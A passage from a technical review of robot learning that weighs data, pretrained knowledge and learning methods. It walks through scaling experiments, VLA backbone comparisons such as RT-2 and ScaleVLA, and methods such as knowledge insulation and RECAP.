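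Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that a system without them may work until it suddenly fails. Park argued that principles of motion and force can guide which data to collect and how to interpret it. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine such models with training on data, because his robots, when trained only on raw data, had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

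Rus and Billard agreed that robots lack data but disagreed about the remedy. Rus wanted laboratories to record more robot experience, while Billard argued that real-world data is so scarce and tasks so varied that collecting more recordings without underlying structure will produce brittle robots. Her view and Park's are partly claims about sample efficiency, because a learner that starts with the laws of motion should need fewer examples. Tedrake's observation bears more directly on the question than either argument because it concerns what happened as the data grew. But the MIT account gives no success rates or dataset sizes, and Tedrake thought robotics would probably need both data and models.

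A later post, It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, makes a historical case for data, crediting the recent surge in robot learning mainly to ALOHA and UMI, two cheap ways of recording demonstrations. The post argues that Diffusion Policy, a better method of imitation learning, mattered less because laboratories still collected data on $30,000 robot arms. But current VLAs combine ideas from ALOHA and Diffusion Policy, so we can't tell from their success which mattered more.

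### What a correlation over a few fields can show

Fields with less data tend to have weaker AI systems, but this is weak evidence that the lack of data is the cause. With only three fields, a ranking by data would match a ranking by performance one time in six by chance. People also discuss robotics and low-resource languages together because both are short of data and both lag, so these fields are not a random sample.

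A field may also lack data because its systems don't yet work well. Waymo gathers driving data every day because its cars already work well enough to carry passengers. Or a third factor may cause both the shortage of data and the lag in capability. Wiping a counter, for example, takes a body, which makes it harder both to do and to record than writing code.

Comparing robotics at different times removes some of these differences. Generalist's dataset nearly doubled between November 2025 and April 2026, and its robots became much more reliable. However, the company credits better algorithms as well as more data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

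The comparisons are more useful for rebutting extreme claims. Robots have learned to fold boxes and pack phones with far less than 100,000 years of recordings, so not every physical skill needs a dataset on that scale. A twenty-year-old can usually clean a kitchen after being awake for about 13 years, not much longer than Xiaomi's 11 years of recordings. That much experience is evidently enough for a learner that also has a sense of touch, a brain shaped by evolution and the freedom to choose what to practise.

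## Experiments that vary the amount of robot data

Several teams have trained robot policies on increasing amounts of data with the same learning method, and tested the robot after each training run.

### Variety matters more than repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the main example of these experiments. The team recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Most of the work used two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad, facing forward. The team trained each policy on a single task, using the Diffusion Policy method.

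In the main experiment, the team recorded 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in every place. They trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places and varied how many demonstrations they used from each, which let them separate the effect of variety from that of repetition. They tested each policy in eight new places, with two new objects and five trials in each place, for 40 trials in total. Testers awarded up to three points for each step, and scores were rescaled so that a perfect run got 1.

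Write *S* for the average score and *X* for the number of places, each with its own object. Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score roughly follows a power law,

1 − *S* = *β*/*X*ᵃ

where *β* sets the scale and *a* sets how quickly the shortfall shrinks. For the mouse task, they predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. The score with 32 places was about 0.93, so shrinking the shortfall from 0.07 to 0.01 would take about 37 times as many. They did not test the prediction. Each curve also has only six points, too few to estimate how much error would remain with unlimited data, so the formula leaves that term out. The fit therefore can't show whether performance would eventually level off.

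Repeating demonstrations in the same place helped much less. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per place. Further recordings of the same bottle on the same table are still domain data, but the policy learns almost nothing from them. The team then recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people did this in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in 87.5% of the towel trials and 90% of the charger trials, all in new places. Performance on simple tasks like these is limited by how many different situations the data covers, and a dataset can contain many hours of recordings but cover few situations.

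A later paper, *Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), did find a ceiling. The policy's input marked the target object with a box, so the policy had to learn only how to handle that object. The researchers recorded 1,600 demonstrations for each of four tasks, covering 16 kinds of object. Performance in new settings improved with the number of kinds of object but flattened towards an upper limit, and the final policies succeeded about 85% of the time in cluttered scenes. But each task was recorded in only four places, so the limit may be partly due to a lack of varied surroundings.

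### From single tasks to thousands of hours

Companies have since run similar experiments on VLAs that learn many tasks. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe LingBot-VLA, a model from the robotics company Robbyant, in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*. They increased its pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperation, recorded on nine kinds of two-armed robot, and tested the resulting models on 25 tabletop tasks with three kinds of robot. The success rate rose throughout this range and had not levelled off at 20,000 hours.

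Even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task, the finished model was unreliable. It succeeded in about 17% of trials on the full set of 100 tasks, with 15 trials per task on each robot, and its partial-completion score was 35%. *π*₀.₅, the successor to *π*₀, succeeded in 13% of trials.

The same trials are weak evidence that robot data helps most on the robot that produced it. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14% of trials on the Galaxea R1 Pro, a robot that features heavily in its pretraining data, and in 3% to 6% on the three other robots. Wu, Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to that data. But LingBot-VLA also did best on the Galaxea, so the robot may just be easier to control.

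*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a more informative experiment because it gives success rates at several data sizes. Because computing power was limited, the comparison used only about 20,000 of the more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings. Xiaomi's researchers pretrained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different shares of those 20,000 hours, then gave every copy the same further training on a smaller dataset of mostly robot recordings. They tested the copies on four chores, including tidying shoes and packing a bag, in places new to the robot.

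Without any handheld recordings, the robot succeeded in 26% of trials. Its success rate rose to 53% with 2,500 hours of recordings, 69% with 10,000 hours, and 75% with 20,000 hours. The gain was largest for tidying shoes, where success went from zero to 75%.

Larger models helped too. With all 20,000 hours, the 2-billion-parameter version succeeded in 61% of trials and the 10-billion version in 79%. On shoes alone, the three sizes scored 58%, 75% and 92%. These percentages match 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12, so they may come from very few trials. Even the full 100,000-hour model completed only 14% of attempts on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, where Xiaomi ranks it first.

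Generalist, which has an even larger dataset, says that its GEN models also improve predictably with more pretraining data. Its newer robots are more reliable, but that doesn't confirm the company's claim, because Generalist changed its algorithms as well as the data.

### Does lower prediction error mean more success?

Many of these experiments also measure prediction error, how much the policy's commands differ from a person's on recordings it was not trained on. Measuring this takes much less work than running robot trials. In Xiaomi's experiment, the improvement in prediction carried over to real robots, which succeeded more often as the data grew and prediction error fell.

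However, the drop in prediction error was a poor guide to how much the robots' success rate improved. Prediction error changed much more with the amount of data than with the size of the model, and Xiaomi's researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck. The robot trials support this conclusion less clearly. Increasing the data eightfold, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, while using a model four times as large raised it by 18.

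Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often failed to track performance on the real robot, so they had people score the trials. One reason may be that a task can have several good solutions. If the person demonstrating the task reached around the left side of a cup and the policy reaches around the right, the error is large but the robot still gets the cup. Another reason may be that a small error while grasping can make the robot drop the cup. Generalist's published comparison of pretraining datasets reports prediction errors, so it is weak evidence about how often the robots would succeed.

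### The cost of precision

A robot on an assembly line may work in the same place all day, but it has to position parts accurately. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many demonstrations this accuracy requires. In the main task, a simulated arm puts a square peg into a square hole, and the gap between peg and hole varies from 10 mm down to 4 mm. The demonstrations came from a script that had access to the exact position of every object. The learning method was again Diffusion Policy.

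At each gap size, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, *N*:

log(failure rate) = *b* − *k* log *N*

The slope *k* was 0.72 at 10 mm and 0.19 at 4 mm. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/*k*) times as many demonstrations, or 2.6 times as many at 10 mm and 38 times as many at 4 mm.

To compare gap sizes, choose a target such as 50% success and solve the equation for *N*:

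log *N* = (*b* − log 0.5)/*k*

This gives one value of *N* for each gap size *P*. Xu and colleagues found that these values closely follow a second formula,

log *N* = *n* + *m*/(*P* − *c*)

where *n* and *m* are fitted constants and *c* is the gap size at which the required number of demonstrations becomes infinite. For the peg at 50% success, *m* is 8.59, *n* is 7.62 and *c* is 2.35 mm. The paper does not give the base of its logarithms, but its two sets of fitted numbers agree only in base 2.

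At 10 mm, *P* − *c* is 7.65. Dividing 8.59 by 7.65 gives 1.12, adding 7.62 gives 8.74, and 2 to the power 8.74 is about 430 demonstrations. The same calculation gives about 1,860 at 5 mm and 7,260 at 4 mm. Tightening the gap from 10 mm to 9 mm takes 12% more demonstrations, while going from 5 mm to 4 mm takes nearly four times as many. If the formula held at 3 mm, the robot would need almost 1.9 million, about 260 times as many as at 4 mm. The number grows this fast because *P* − *c* shrinks towards zero as the gap narrows.

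These larger numbers are extrapolations, since the paper's listed dataset sizes run from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. The second formula was also fitted using extrapolated estimates, like the first equation's figure of about 25 million demonstrations for 90% success at 4 mm, so its close match to the points is less impressive than it looks. The general pattern that data helps less as the tolerance tightens is better supported, because it appears in all three tasks the team tried.

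The limit *c* depends on what the robot can see as well as on the task. Removing the wrist camera raised it from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm, so on this formula no number of demonstrations would make up for the missing camera at 3 mm. A missing camera is a confounder, another cause that could produce the same lag as missing data. An engineer who looked only at the failures might order more demonstrations when the robot needed a better view.

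Clearer demonstrations lowered the limit to 1.27 mm. The original script paused at the hole to correct the peg's alignment and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A more direct script succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept just the successful demonstrations, and policies learned better from those. The researchers suggest that the corrections confused the policy because they paired similar camera views with different movements.

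### How many demonstrations a VLA needs

Diffusion Policy learned each of these tasks separately. A VLA has already been trained on far more data, so it may need fewer demonstrations of a new task. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks, and ran over 550,000 trials.

One group of ten tasks varies where the objects are. With all 432 demonstrations for the group, *π*₀ and *π*₀.₅ both succeeded about 97% of the time. With only 50, or about five per task, *π*₀.₅ still reached 94% but *π*₀ reached 63%. The difference was larger on a group of longer tasks, where *π*₀.₅ did better with 25 demonstrations than *π*₀ did with 100. The two models share an architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining, which for *π*₀.₅ combined varied robot data with web data. The number of demonstrations a task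 requires can therefore vary even for a single architecture.

Trials on physical robots support this. After fine-tuning on an average of less than ten hours of recordings per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of trials on four new tasks, while *π*₀.₅ succeeded in 40%. Each figure comes from only ten trials per task. In a test on eight tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than *π*₀.₅ did with 130.

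More pretraining does not always reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs. GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 had more pretraining data than N1.5, yet N1.5 did better on all three groups of short tasks at every number of demonstrations that Chand and Villa Floran tested on all three models. With 25 demonstrations of the layout tasks, N1.5 succeeded 45% of the time, N1.7 28% and N1.6 5%. This counts against a simple version of the broad-knowledge claim, although the three models also differ in size and design, and some of the GR00T runs were unfinished. All the scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best a model achieved at any point in its training.

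### What the slopes imply

One way to compare the fitted curves is to calculate how much more data would halve the remaining shortfall, which is in the testers' score for Lin and colleagues and is the failure rate in the other rows.

| Experiment | What grows | Increase needed to halve the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, placing a mouse | Places, each with a new mouse | About 4 times |
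| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, four chores | Hours of handheld recordings | About 10 times |
| Xu and colleagues, peg with a 10 mm gap | Demonstrations | 2.6 times |
| Xu and colleagues, peg with a 4 mm gap | Demonstrations | 38 times |

More data helps in all of these experiments, but high reliability seems to require far more of it. If Xiaomi's trend continued, raising success from 75% to 99% would take about 40,000 times as much data, or 90,000 years of recordings. This is close to Goldberg's 100,000 years only by coincidence. If the robot had succeeded in 80% of trials at 20,000 hours rather than 75%, the same calculation would give about 3,300 years. A few lucky or unlucky trials could make that difference, so the estimate is too uncertain to use for planning how much data to collect.

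The slopes also don't show whether knowledge or algorithms are the bottleneck, because each curve describes only one learner. Xiaomi's recordings nearly tripled the success rate, but a better learner might reach the same rate with far less data.

The results of these experiments depended heavily on the model being trained. In Xu and colleagues' task of rolling a ball to a target, a small network showed no clear improvement as the data grew, but a larger network improved steadily. Chand and Villa Floran found that *π*₀.₅ succeeded on 98% of the longer tasks when they trained its whole network on the demonstrations, and on 47% when they froze its backbone. The difference was largest in Lin and colleagues' comparison of two policies trained on the same water-pouring demonstrations. The policy whose vision network had already learned from a large collection of images scored 0.90, and the one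 whose vision network started from scratch scored 0.03.

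## Experiments that vary pretraining and hold robot data fixed

If robots can use what a model has learned from web text and images, better pretraining should make them more capable without new demonstrations. Researchers test this by training policies on the same robot demonstrations and changing only the pretrained model each policy starts from.

### Web knowledge in an office kitchen

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model". Its models were vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters, trained further on demonstrations collected over 17 months from 13 robots in an office kitchen. The models output each movement as a short string of numbers, just as they output words.

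The researchers compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier policy that learned from the same demonstrations without a pretrained vision-language model. On familiar tasks, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time and the two versions of RT-2 91% and 93%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1's success rate fell to 32% and that of both RT-2 versions to 62%. They also tested instructions that no demonstration had covered, such as moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or a banana to the sum of two plus one. RT-1 succeeded in 17% of these trials, and the two versions of RT-2 in 60% and 40%.

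RT-1 has 35 million parameters, so this comparison doesn't isolate pretraining. A second experiment kept the network size fixed at 5 billion parameters. The network succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar trials when trained from scratch on the robot data, and in 42% when pretrained first. The from-scratch network did worse than the much smaller RT-1, which succeeded in 32%. This suggests that there were too few demonstrations for a network of that size, and therefore that part of the value of pretraining is making large networks usable. Pretraining gave a gain of 33 percentage points over the same network trained from scratch, but the pretrained network beat RT-1 by only 10.

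The 55-billion-parameter version reached 52% when its later training used only robot data and 63% when the researchers kept mixing in the original web data. They think the mixture prevented the model from losing earlier knowledge, a problem that a later technique called knowledge insulation also addresses.

Web training did not teach the robot new movements. Brohan and colleagues report that RT-2 was poor at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and gripping objects by the handle. In a related tabletop test, the robot moved to a pen as instructed but then let the pen roll off the table. Brohan and colleagues attribute the failures to demonstrations that covered too few skills. RT-2 therefore supports the broad-knowledge claim about choosing what to reach for, and it fits the domain-data claim about how to move, although nobody tested whether more varied demonstrations would have fixed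 these failures.

### The same demonstrations with a much larger backbone

Most VLAs still use fairly small backbones. After trials in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much a very large backbone would add to a learned policy. It compared six backbones, from 2 billion parameters (2B) to the 552 billion of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

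Every backbone stayed frozen, so the robot training could not change it. For each stretch of movement, the backbone processed the camera images and the instruction once, without writing out any reasoning, and an action expert turned the result into commands. The action experts had the same design and random starting values, apart from an input layer fitted to each backbone, and learned from the same demonstrations. Any benefit of the larger backbone therefore came from how it represented the scene.

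The main test used two groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that Chand and Villa Floran also used. Success in the Goal group depends heavily on understanding the instruction, while the Long group requires the robot to complete several steps in a row. Each policy had 5,000 training steps, and each success rate comes from 500 trials. The three smaller backbones in this test belong to NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 family.

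| Tasks and demonstrations per task | 2B | 8B | 32B | 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| Goal, 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Goal, 25 | 85.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| Goal, 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Long, 5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| Long, 10 | 56.0% | 65.2% | 66.4% | 75.0% |
| Long, 25 | 69.6% | 65.6% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Long, 50 | 82.4% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% |

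The largest backbone helped most with the fewest demonstrations, as the broad-knowledge claim predicts. At 50 demonstrations, the four backbones were within five points of each other on Long, with the 8B model slightly ahead. On Goal, the 32B model had caught up with the largest, while the two smaller models were still 7 to 10 points behind.

### Pretraining measured in demonstrations

These results also give an effective-data figure relative to the 2B backbone. That backbone is itself pretrained, so the figure measures the larger model's advantage over it, not the value of pretraining as a whole.

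On Goal, the 552B backbone reached 87.8% with 10 demonstrations per task, while the 2B backbone reached only 85.6% with 50. The 2B backbone would therefore need more than five times as many demonstrations to match the larger one's result.

On Long, the 552B backbone reached 75.0% with 10 demonstrations. The 2B backbone passed that level somewhere between 25 demonstrations (69.6%) and 50 (82.4%). If its success rate rises by equal steps each time the data doubles, it covered this fraction of the doubling:

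(75.0 − 69.6)/(82.4 − 69.6) = 0.42

The matching number is then 25 × 2^0.42, or about 33 demonstrations, so the effective data is about 23 demonstrations per task and the factor is a little over three. With 5 demonstrations, the same method gives a factor of about four on Goal and three on Long.

The factor of five on Goal is sensitive to small changes in score, because the 2B backbone barely improved between 25 and 50 demonstrations. If the 552B backbone had scored 85% instead of 87.8%, the factor would have been about 2.5, and chance alone could shift a result from 500 trials by about three points. The factor would probably also be below five if the baseline were another 2B model, Qwen3-VL, which reached 90.4% on Goal with the full set of demonstrations.

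Training time makes a bigger difference. With 5 Goal demonstrations, the 2B backbone improved from 39.4% to 69.6% when Yu and colleagues trained its action expert for eight times as long. The 552B backbone stayed at about 77% from 2,000 steps to 20,000. The longer training therefore reduced the gap from 38 points to about 8, so most of the original gap came from how quickly the policies learned from the same five demonstrations. On Long, the gap was still 21 points after 20,000 steps. The effective-data figures are all based on the shorter training, so they probably overstate how many demonstrations a better backbone saves.

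### Unfamiliar scenes

Yu and colleagues also tested their LIBERO policies, without retraining them, on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or the surroundings. The policy with the 552B backbone averaged 45.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best policy with a smaller backbone. This advantage came entirely from the Goal tasks. In another group of tasks, which tests handling of different objects, the 552B policy scored 31.2% when the surroundings changed, while a policy with a 32B backbone scored 32.4%.

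On RoboCasa, a simulation of kitchen tasks, the robot worked in kitchens unlike those in its training data. With 30 demonstrations per task, the 552B backbone succeeded in 30.7% of trials and the best smaller one in 25.6%. With 100, they reached 54.9% and 45.6%. The larger backbone's advantage grew from about five percentage points to nine as data increased, whereas on LIBERO it shrank. The ratio between the two success rates stayed at about 1.2.

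The saving in demonstrations was also smaller. The 2B Cosmos model would have needed about 48 demonstrations to match the 552B backbone's result with 30, a factor of 1.6. This may be because policies trained on 30 demonstrations often had not learned the movements yet, so a better understanding of the kitchen could do little to help. The RoboCasa result counts against a simple version of the broad-knowledge claim, in which pretraining always matters most when domain data is scarce.

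### Plugging in a charger

In the physical test, a two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger with its right arm, pass it to its left arm, and plug it into a power strip. All the policies learned from the same 303 recordings, of which 171 showed the whole task and 132 showed only the insertion. Each policy had ten trials with the charger near its usual position and fifteen with the charger or the power strip moved.

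| Backbone | Usual position | Moved | Median time to insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 seconds |
| *π*₀.₅ | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 seconds |
| DeepSeek, 552B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 seconds |

The times cover only successful trials from the usual position. From that position, every policy picked up the charger and handed it over, and all the failures came during insertion. Prediction error again did not predict these failures. The 2B and 552B policies had almost the same error on recordings they had not trained on, but one succeeded more than twice as often as the other.

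The trials were too few to be confident in the difference between the 2B and 552B policies. If the two were equally reliable, a gap as wide as 4 against 9 would occur about one time in 17. The 552B policy leads *π*₀.₅ by one trial in each setting.

The backbone of *π*₀.₅ is small but had already trained on a large amount of robot data, and it did almost as well as a backbone with 552 billion parameters. Data from other robots may therefore be able to replace most of what a much larger general model provides. A laboratory could choose whichever was cheaper. Running the large model took four high-end GPUs, while the small backbones each needed one.

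### Differences other than size

The backbones in ScaleVLA differ in more than size. On RoboCasa, going from 2B to 32B parameters made almost no difference. The whole improvement appeared with DeepSeek, which comes from a different developer and has a different design, a mixture of experts that uses only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek also typically gave the action expert 568 tokens per observation, compared with 212 from the smaller backbones. The extra tokens could help the robot see fine detail.

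*GroundingPI* (2026) describes a way to remove this last confounder. It converts every backbone's output to the same number of tokens of the same width before passing them to an identical action expert. ScaleVLA lacks this control and has only one training run per policy. Yu and colleagues also do not say whether DeepSeek's pretraining included robot recordings. If it did, part of the gain would come from domain data.

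Freezing may also put the small backbones at a disadvantage, because developers often train the backbone on robot data too. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of freezing only the vision encoder, the part of the backbone that processes images. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose training data comes from real robots, the success rate fell from 48% to 24% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 55% to 13% with PaliGemma. A 2B backbone that could adapt to the robot's cameras might close some of the gap to the 552B one. Yu and colleagues compare the backbones fairly as fixed sources of knowledge, but their results may underrate how well a small one would perform in ordinary use.

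### Better models do not always make better robots

*VLM4VLA* is evidence that robots do not always improve when general models do, although ScaleVLA might suggest otherwise. Zhang and colleagues turned nine vision-language models into robot policies using a single recipe, which added less than 1% new parameters. They compared each model's scores on general tests, such as answering questions about images, with its success at controlling simulated robots.

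The two were strongly correlated (0.84) on Calvin, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row. The correlation was −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO, but with only nine models, neither is reliably different from zero. The best backbone on SimplerEnv was the smallest, Kosmos-2, which succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the largest, which has about 30 billion parameters. Even on Calvin, the 2B model in the Qwen3-VL family slightly outperformed the 30B one.

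The correlations are rough. PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 are not general-purpose models, so Zhang and colleagues used their scores on a few specialised tests and lowered them to compensate. None of the nine models was close in size to DeepSeek's, so a benefit that appears only at very large scale would not have shown up.

Trials on physical robots had similar results. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three backbones and finds that larger ones were not consistently better. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma 2 ever folded a shirt. General models can also vary widely in performance when they only plan a robot's actions. In *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a two-armed robot completed 80% of its trials when OpenAI's o3 planned its actions and 5% when the newer GPT-5.2 did, because GPT-5.2 mostly failed to produce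 workable long plans.

Pretraining of some kind still matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained PaliGemma's network from scratch, its success on SimplerEnv dropped from 55% to 15%. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with another model, Qwen3-VL-4B. On 24 household tasks for a simulated humanoid, pretraining raised success from 20% to 50% with a very simple action module and from 30% to 52% with a more capable one. The better module made up for about a quarter of the benefit of pretraining using the same robot data, so some of what looks like missing knowledge in these experiments is a weakness in the method.

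### Objects, positions and contact

Knowledge of objects and instructions transfers most readily. RT-2 could find a celebrity's picture that no demonstration had included, and the 552B backbone led on LIBERO-PRO only on tasks that depend on the instruction. The language side of a backbone seems to need little adjustment for robots. When Zhang and colleagues froze the part that represents words, success on SimplerEnv changed by no more than three points, a small fraction of the loss from freezing the vision encoder.

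Spatial precision transfers less well. A model can recognise a mug without representing exactly where its handle is, and ordinary questions about images rarely require such precision. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict robot movements from real photographs, then froze its vision encoder and trained the policy as usual. Success rose from 28% to 46% if the encoder could change during the first stage, but stayed at 28% if only the language part could. The vision encoder evidently lacked information that movement requires, and robot data supplied it.

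Researchers have also tried to teach spatial skills through questions and answers, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues improved a model's ability to point at a requested location by about 20%, but the resulting robot did slightly worse on Calvin. None of the seven kinds of extra training they tried raised the Calvin score. Lin, Huang and colleagues found that training a model to locate the object or place named in an instruction helped most consistently, though usually by three points or less. Training on spatial relations or planning often made the robot worse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboInter* that questions built from 230,000 annotated robot recordings did improve their policies. These questions cover where the gripper made contact and the path it took, so they may teach something closer to movement.

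Training a backbone directly for action has produced larger gains. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports improvements of 7.6 to 21.4 points from this kind of further pretraining, with the action module and final robot data unchanged. Its model also outperformed NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on a set of humanoid tasks with a fifth of the data, another apparent fivefold saving. But GR00T N1.6 is a different system and performed weakly in Chand and Villa Floran's trials. The extra pretraining was also aimed at robot control, so the saving doesn't show how much web text and images help by themselves.

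The evidence that pretraining helps is weakest for contact, meaning how objects push back, slip or bend. The charger trials come closest to showing this, since the 552B backbone's advantage appeared during insertion. But the robot had to line up the plug as well as push it in, so a backbone that saw the socket more clearly would also have done better. On DexJoCo, a set of simulated tasks for two dexterous hands, the 552B backbone averaged 42% when only the objects varied, four points more than the best smaller one. When everything varied, no backbone completed the assembly task more than 1.3% of the time. Researchers could separate the effects of sight and contact by varying how tightly the socket grips the plug without changing how the socket looks.

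## Experiments that change the learning method and hold data fixed

If robots are limited mainly by how well they learn, a better learning method should improve them without new data. Roboticists have changed their methods several times since 2023, and some of their comparisons train each method on the same data.

### Predicting a whole movement at once

Most current VLAs build on action chunking and diffusion, two ideas that became popular in 2023. In action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of commands instead of one at a time. Larchenko and colleagues' policy, for example, predicts 30. A policy that issues 50 commands a second but commits to one-second chunks chooses what to do once a second instead of 50 times, so it has fewer chances to drift away from anything its demonstrators did.

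Diffusion helps when a task has several good solutions. Suppose half the demonstrators reach 5 cm to the left of a cup and half reach 5 cm to the right. A policy trained to predict a single position with the least squared error will output the average, which is the position of the cup itself. A diffusion policy starts from random noise, so some starting points lead to the left and others to the right. Larchenko and colleagues' policy also starts from random noise, using a similar method called flow matching.

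A policy can generate movements by flow matching or write them as a string of tokens, as RT-2 did. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) lists results for both approaches on LIBERO. On the longest tasks, *π*₀, which uses flow matching, succeeded 85.2% of the time, and a version that writes compressed tokens succeeded 60.2% of the time. On two of the other task groups, their success rates were within two percentage points of each other. The token version is also slow, needing about three-quarters of a second to plan one second of movement, and it took twice as long to clear a table as the policy the paper proposes.

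### Protecting what the backbone knows

Flow matching has a drawback too, because the action expert starts with random parameters. Its errors are large early in training, and the corrections flow back into the pretrained backbone and disrupt what it learned from text and images. In one trial, Driess and colleagues told a robot running *π*₀ to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

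Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks those corrections, so the action expert can use the backbone's output but can't change the backbone. The backbone learns about movement by predicting the same recorded actions encoded as tokens, which resembles its original training. Only the faster action expert produces movements when the robot runs. The team also mixes ordinary image and text data into the training.

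On the table-clearing task, *π*₀ needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated policy to reach a similar level. The extra steps reuse the same recordings, so insulation saves computing time but not demonstrations. Success rates improved less consistently. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks for physical robots, the insulated policy scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and *π*₀ scored 0.49 ± 0.09. On the longest LIBERO tasks, the two scored within a point of each other.

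*π*₀ also trained without the image and text data, so it differs from the insulated policy in both data and method. A cleaner comparison removes only the block. On a task of putting household items in a drawer in an unfamiliar room, the unblocked version followed instructions less well and scored lower than the insulated policy. The two did about equally well at clearing tables with a single type of robot.

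Freezing the backbone completely would also protect it, but Driess and colleagues' frozen version scored zero on the drawer task. The frozen backbones in ScaleVLA did far better, though mostly in simulation. Knowledge insulation changes the algorithm, but it works largely by letting the robot use knowledge the backbone already had, so its gains support both the broad-knowledge claim and the algorithm claim.

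### Practice on the robot

A policy that only imitates learns little about correcting mistakes that its demonstrators never made. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task and learns from the results. This used to take a huge number of attempts. QT-Opt, a 2018 system, learned grasping from over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

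Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗₀.₆*, describe a method called RECAP that Physical Intelligence used to train a whole VLA this way. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how many time steps remain until the task is done. The program then scores each stretch of movement by its advantage:

advantage = steps expected before − steps expected after − steps taken

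Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 70. The advantage is 100 − 70 − 10 = 20, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 130, the advantage is −40. The policy trains on both good and bad attempts, with a text label stating whether each movement's advantage was positive or negative. When the robot is working, the program supplies the positive label, so the policy produces movements like those associated with progress.

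Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no human corrections, raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. For making espresso and folding more varied laundry, the number of tasks completed per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved.

RECAP changes the data as well as the algorithm, because the robot's practice creates new recordings. For box assembly, each round added 960 attempts, and a person could step in during 360 of them. With a limit of ten minutes per attempt, that is up to 160 hours of recordings. This is small compared with the tens of thousands of hours used in pretraining, but the new recordings contain the robot's own mistakes, which demonstrations mostly lack. Amin and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on an equal amount of extra demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the method.

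One experiment compared three learning methods, RECAP, AWR and PPO, on the same new recordings of the T-shirt folding task. AWR mostly ignores poor attempts. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the policy in small steps. Policies trained with AWR or PPO completed far fewer folds per hour than the one trained with RECAP, and they improved little, if at all, on the starting policy. The new recordings were therefore of little use without a suitable method.

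Amin and colleagues also note that their robots explore little, mostly repeating what they already tend to do. *ExToken* (2026) proposes a more structured way for VLAs to try alternatives. Other researchers run reinforcement learning in simulators, where many attempts are easy to run.

### Learning during the task

RECAP changes a policy only between rounds of practice. RoboTTT, from NVIDIA, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin, also adjusts while the robot is working. As Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues explain in *RoboTTT* (2026), most VLAs see only the current camera images or a few recent ones. RoboTTT adds small networks to NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and their parameters *W* keep changing during the task. At each moment the program computes two lists of numbers from the current input, a key *k* and a value *v*, and updates *W* so that the small network *f* gets better at producing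 *v* from *k*:

*W* ← *W* − *η*∇‖*f*(*k*) − *v*‖²

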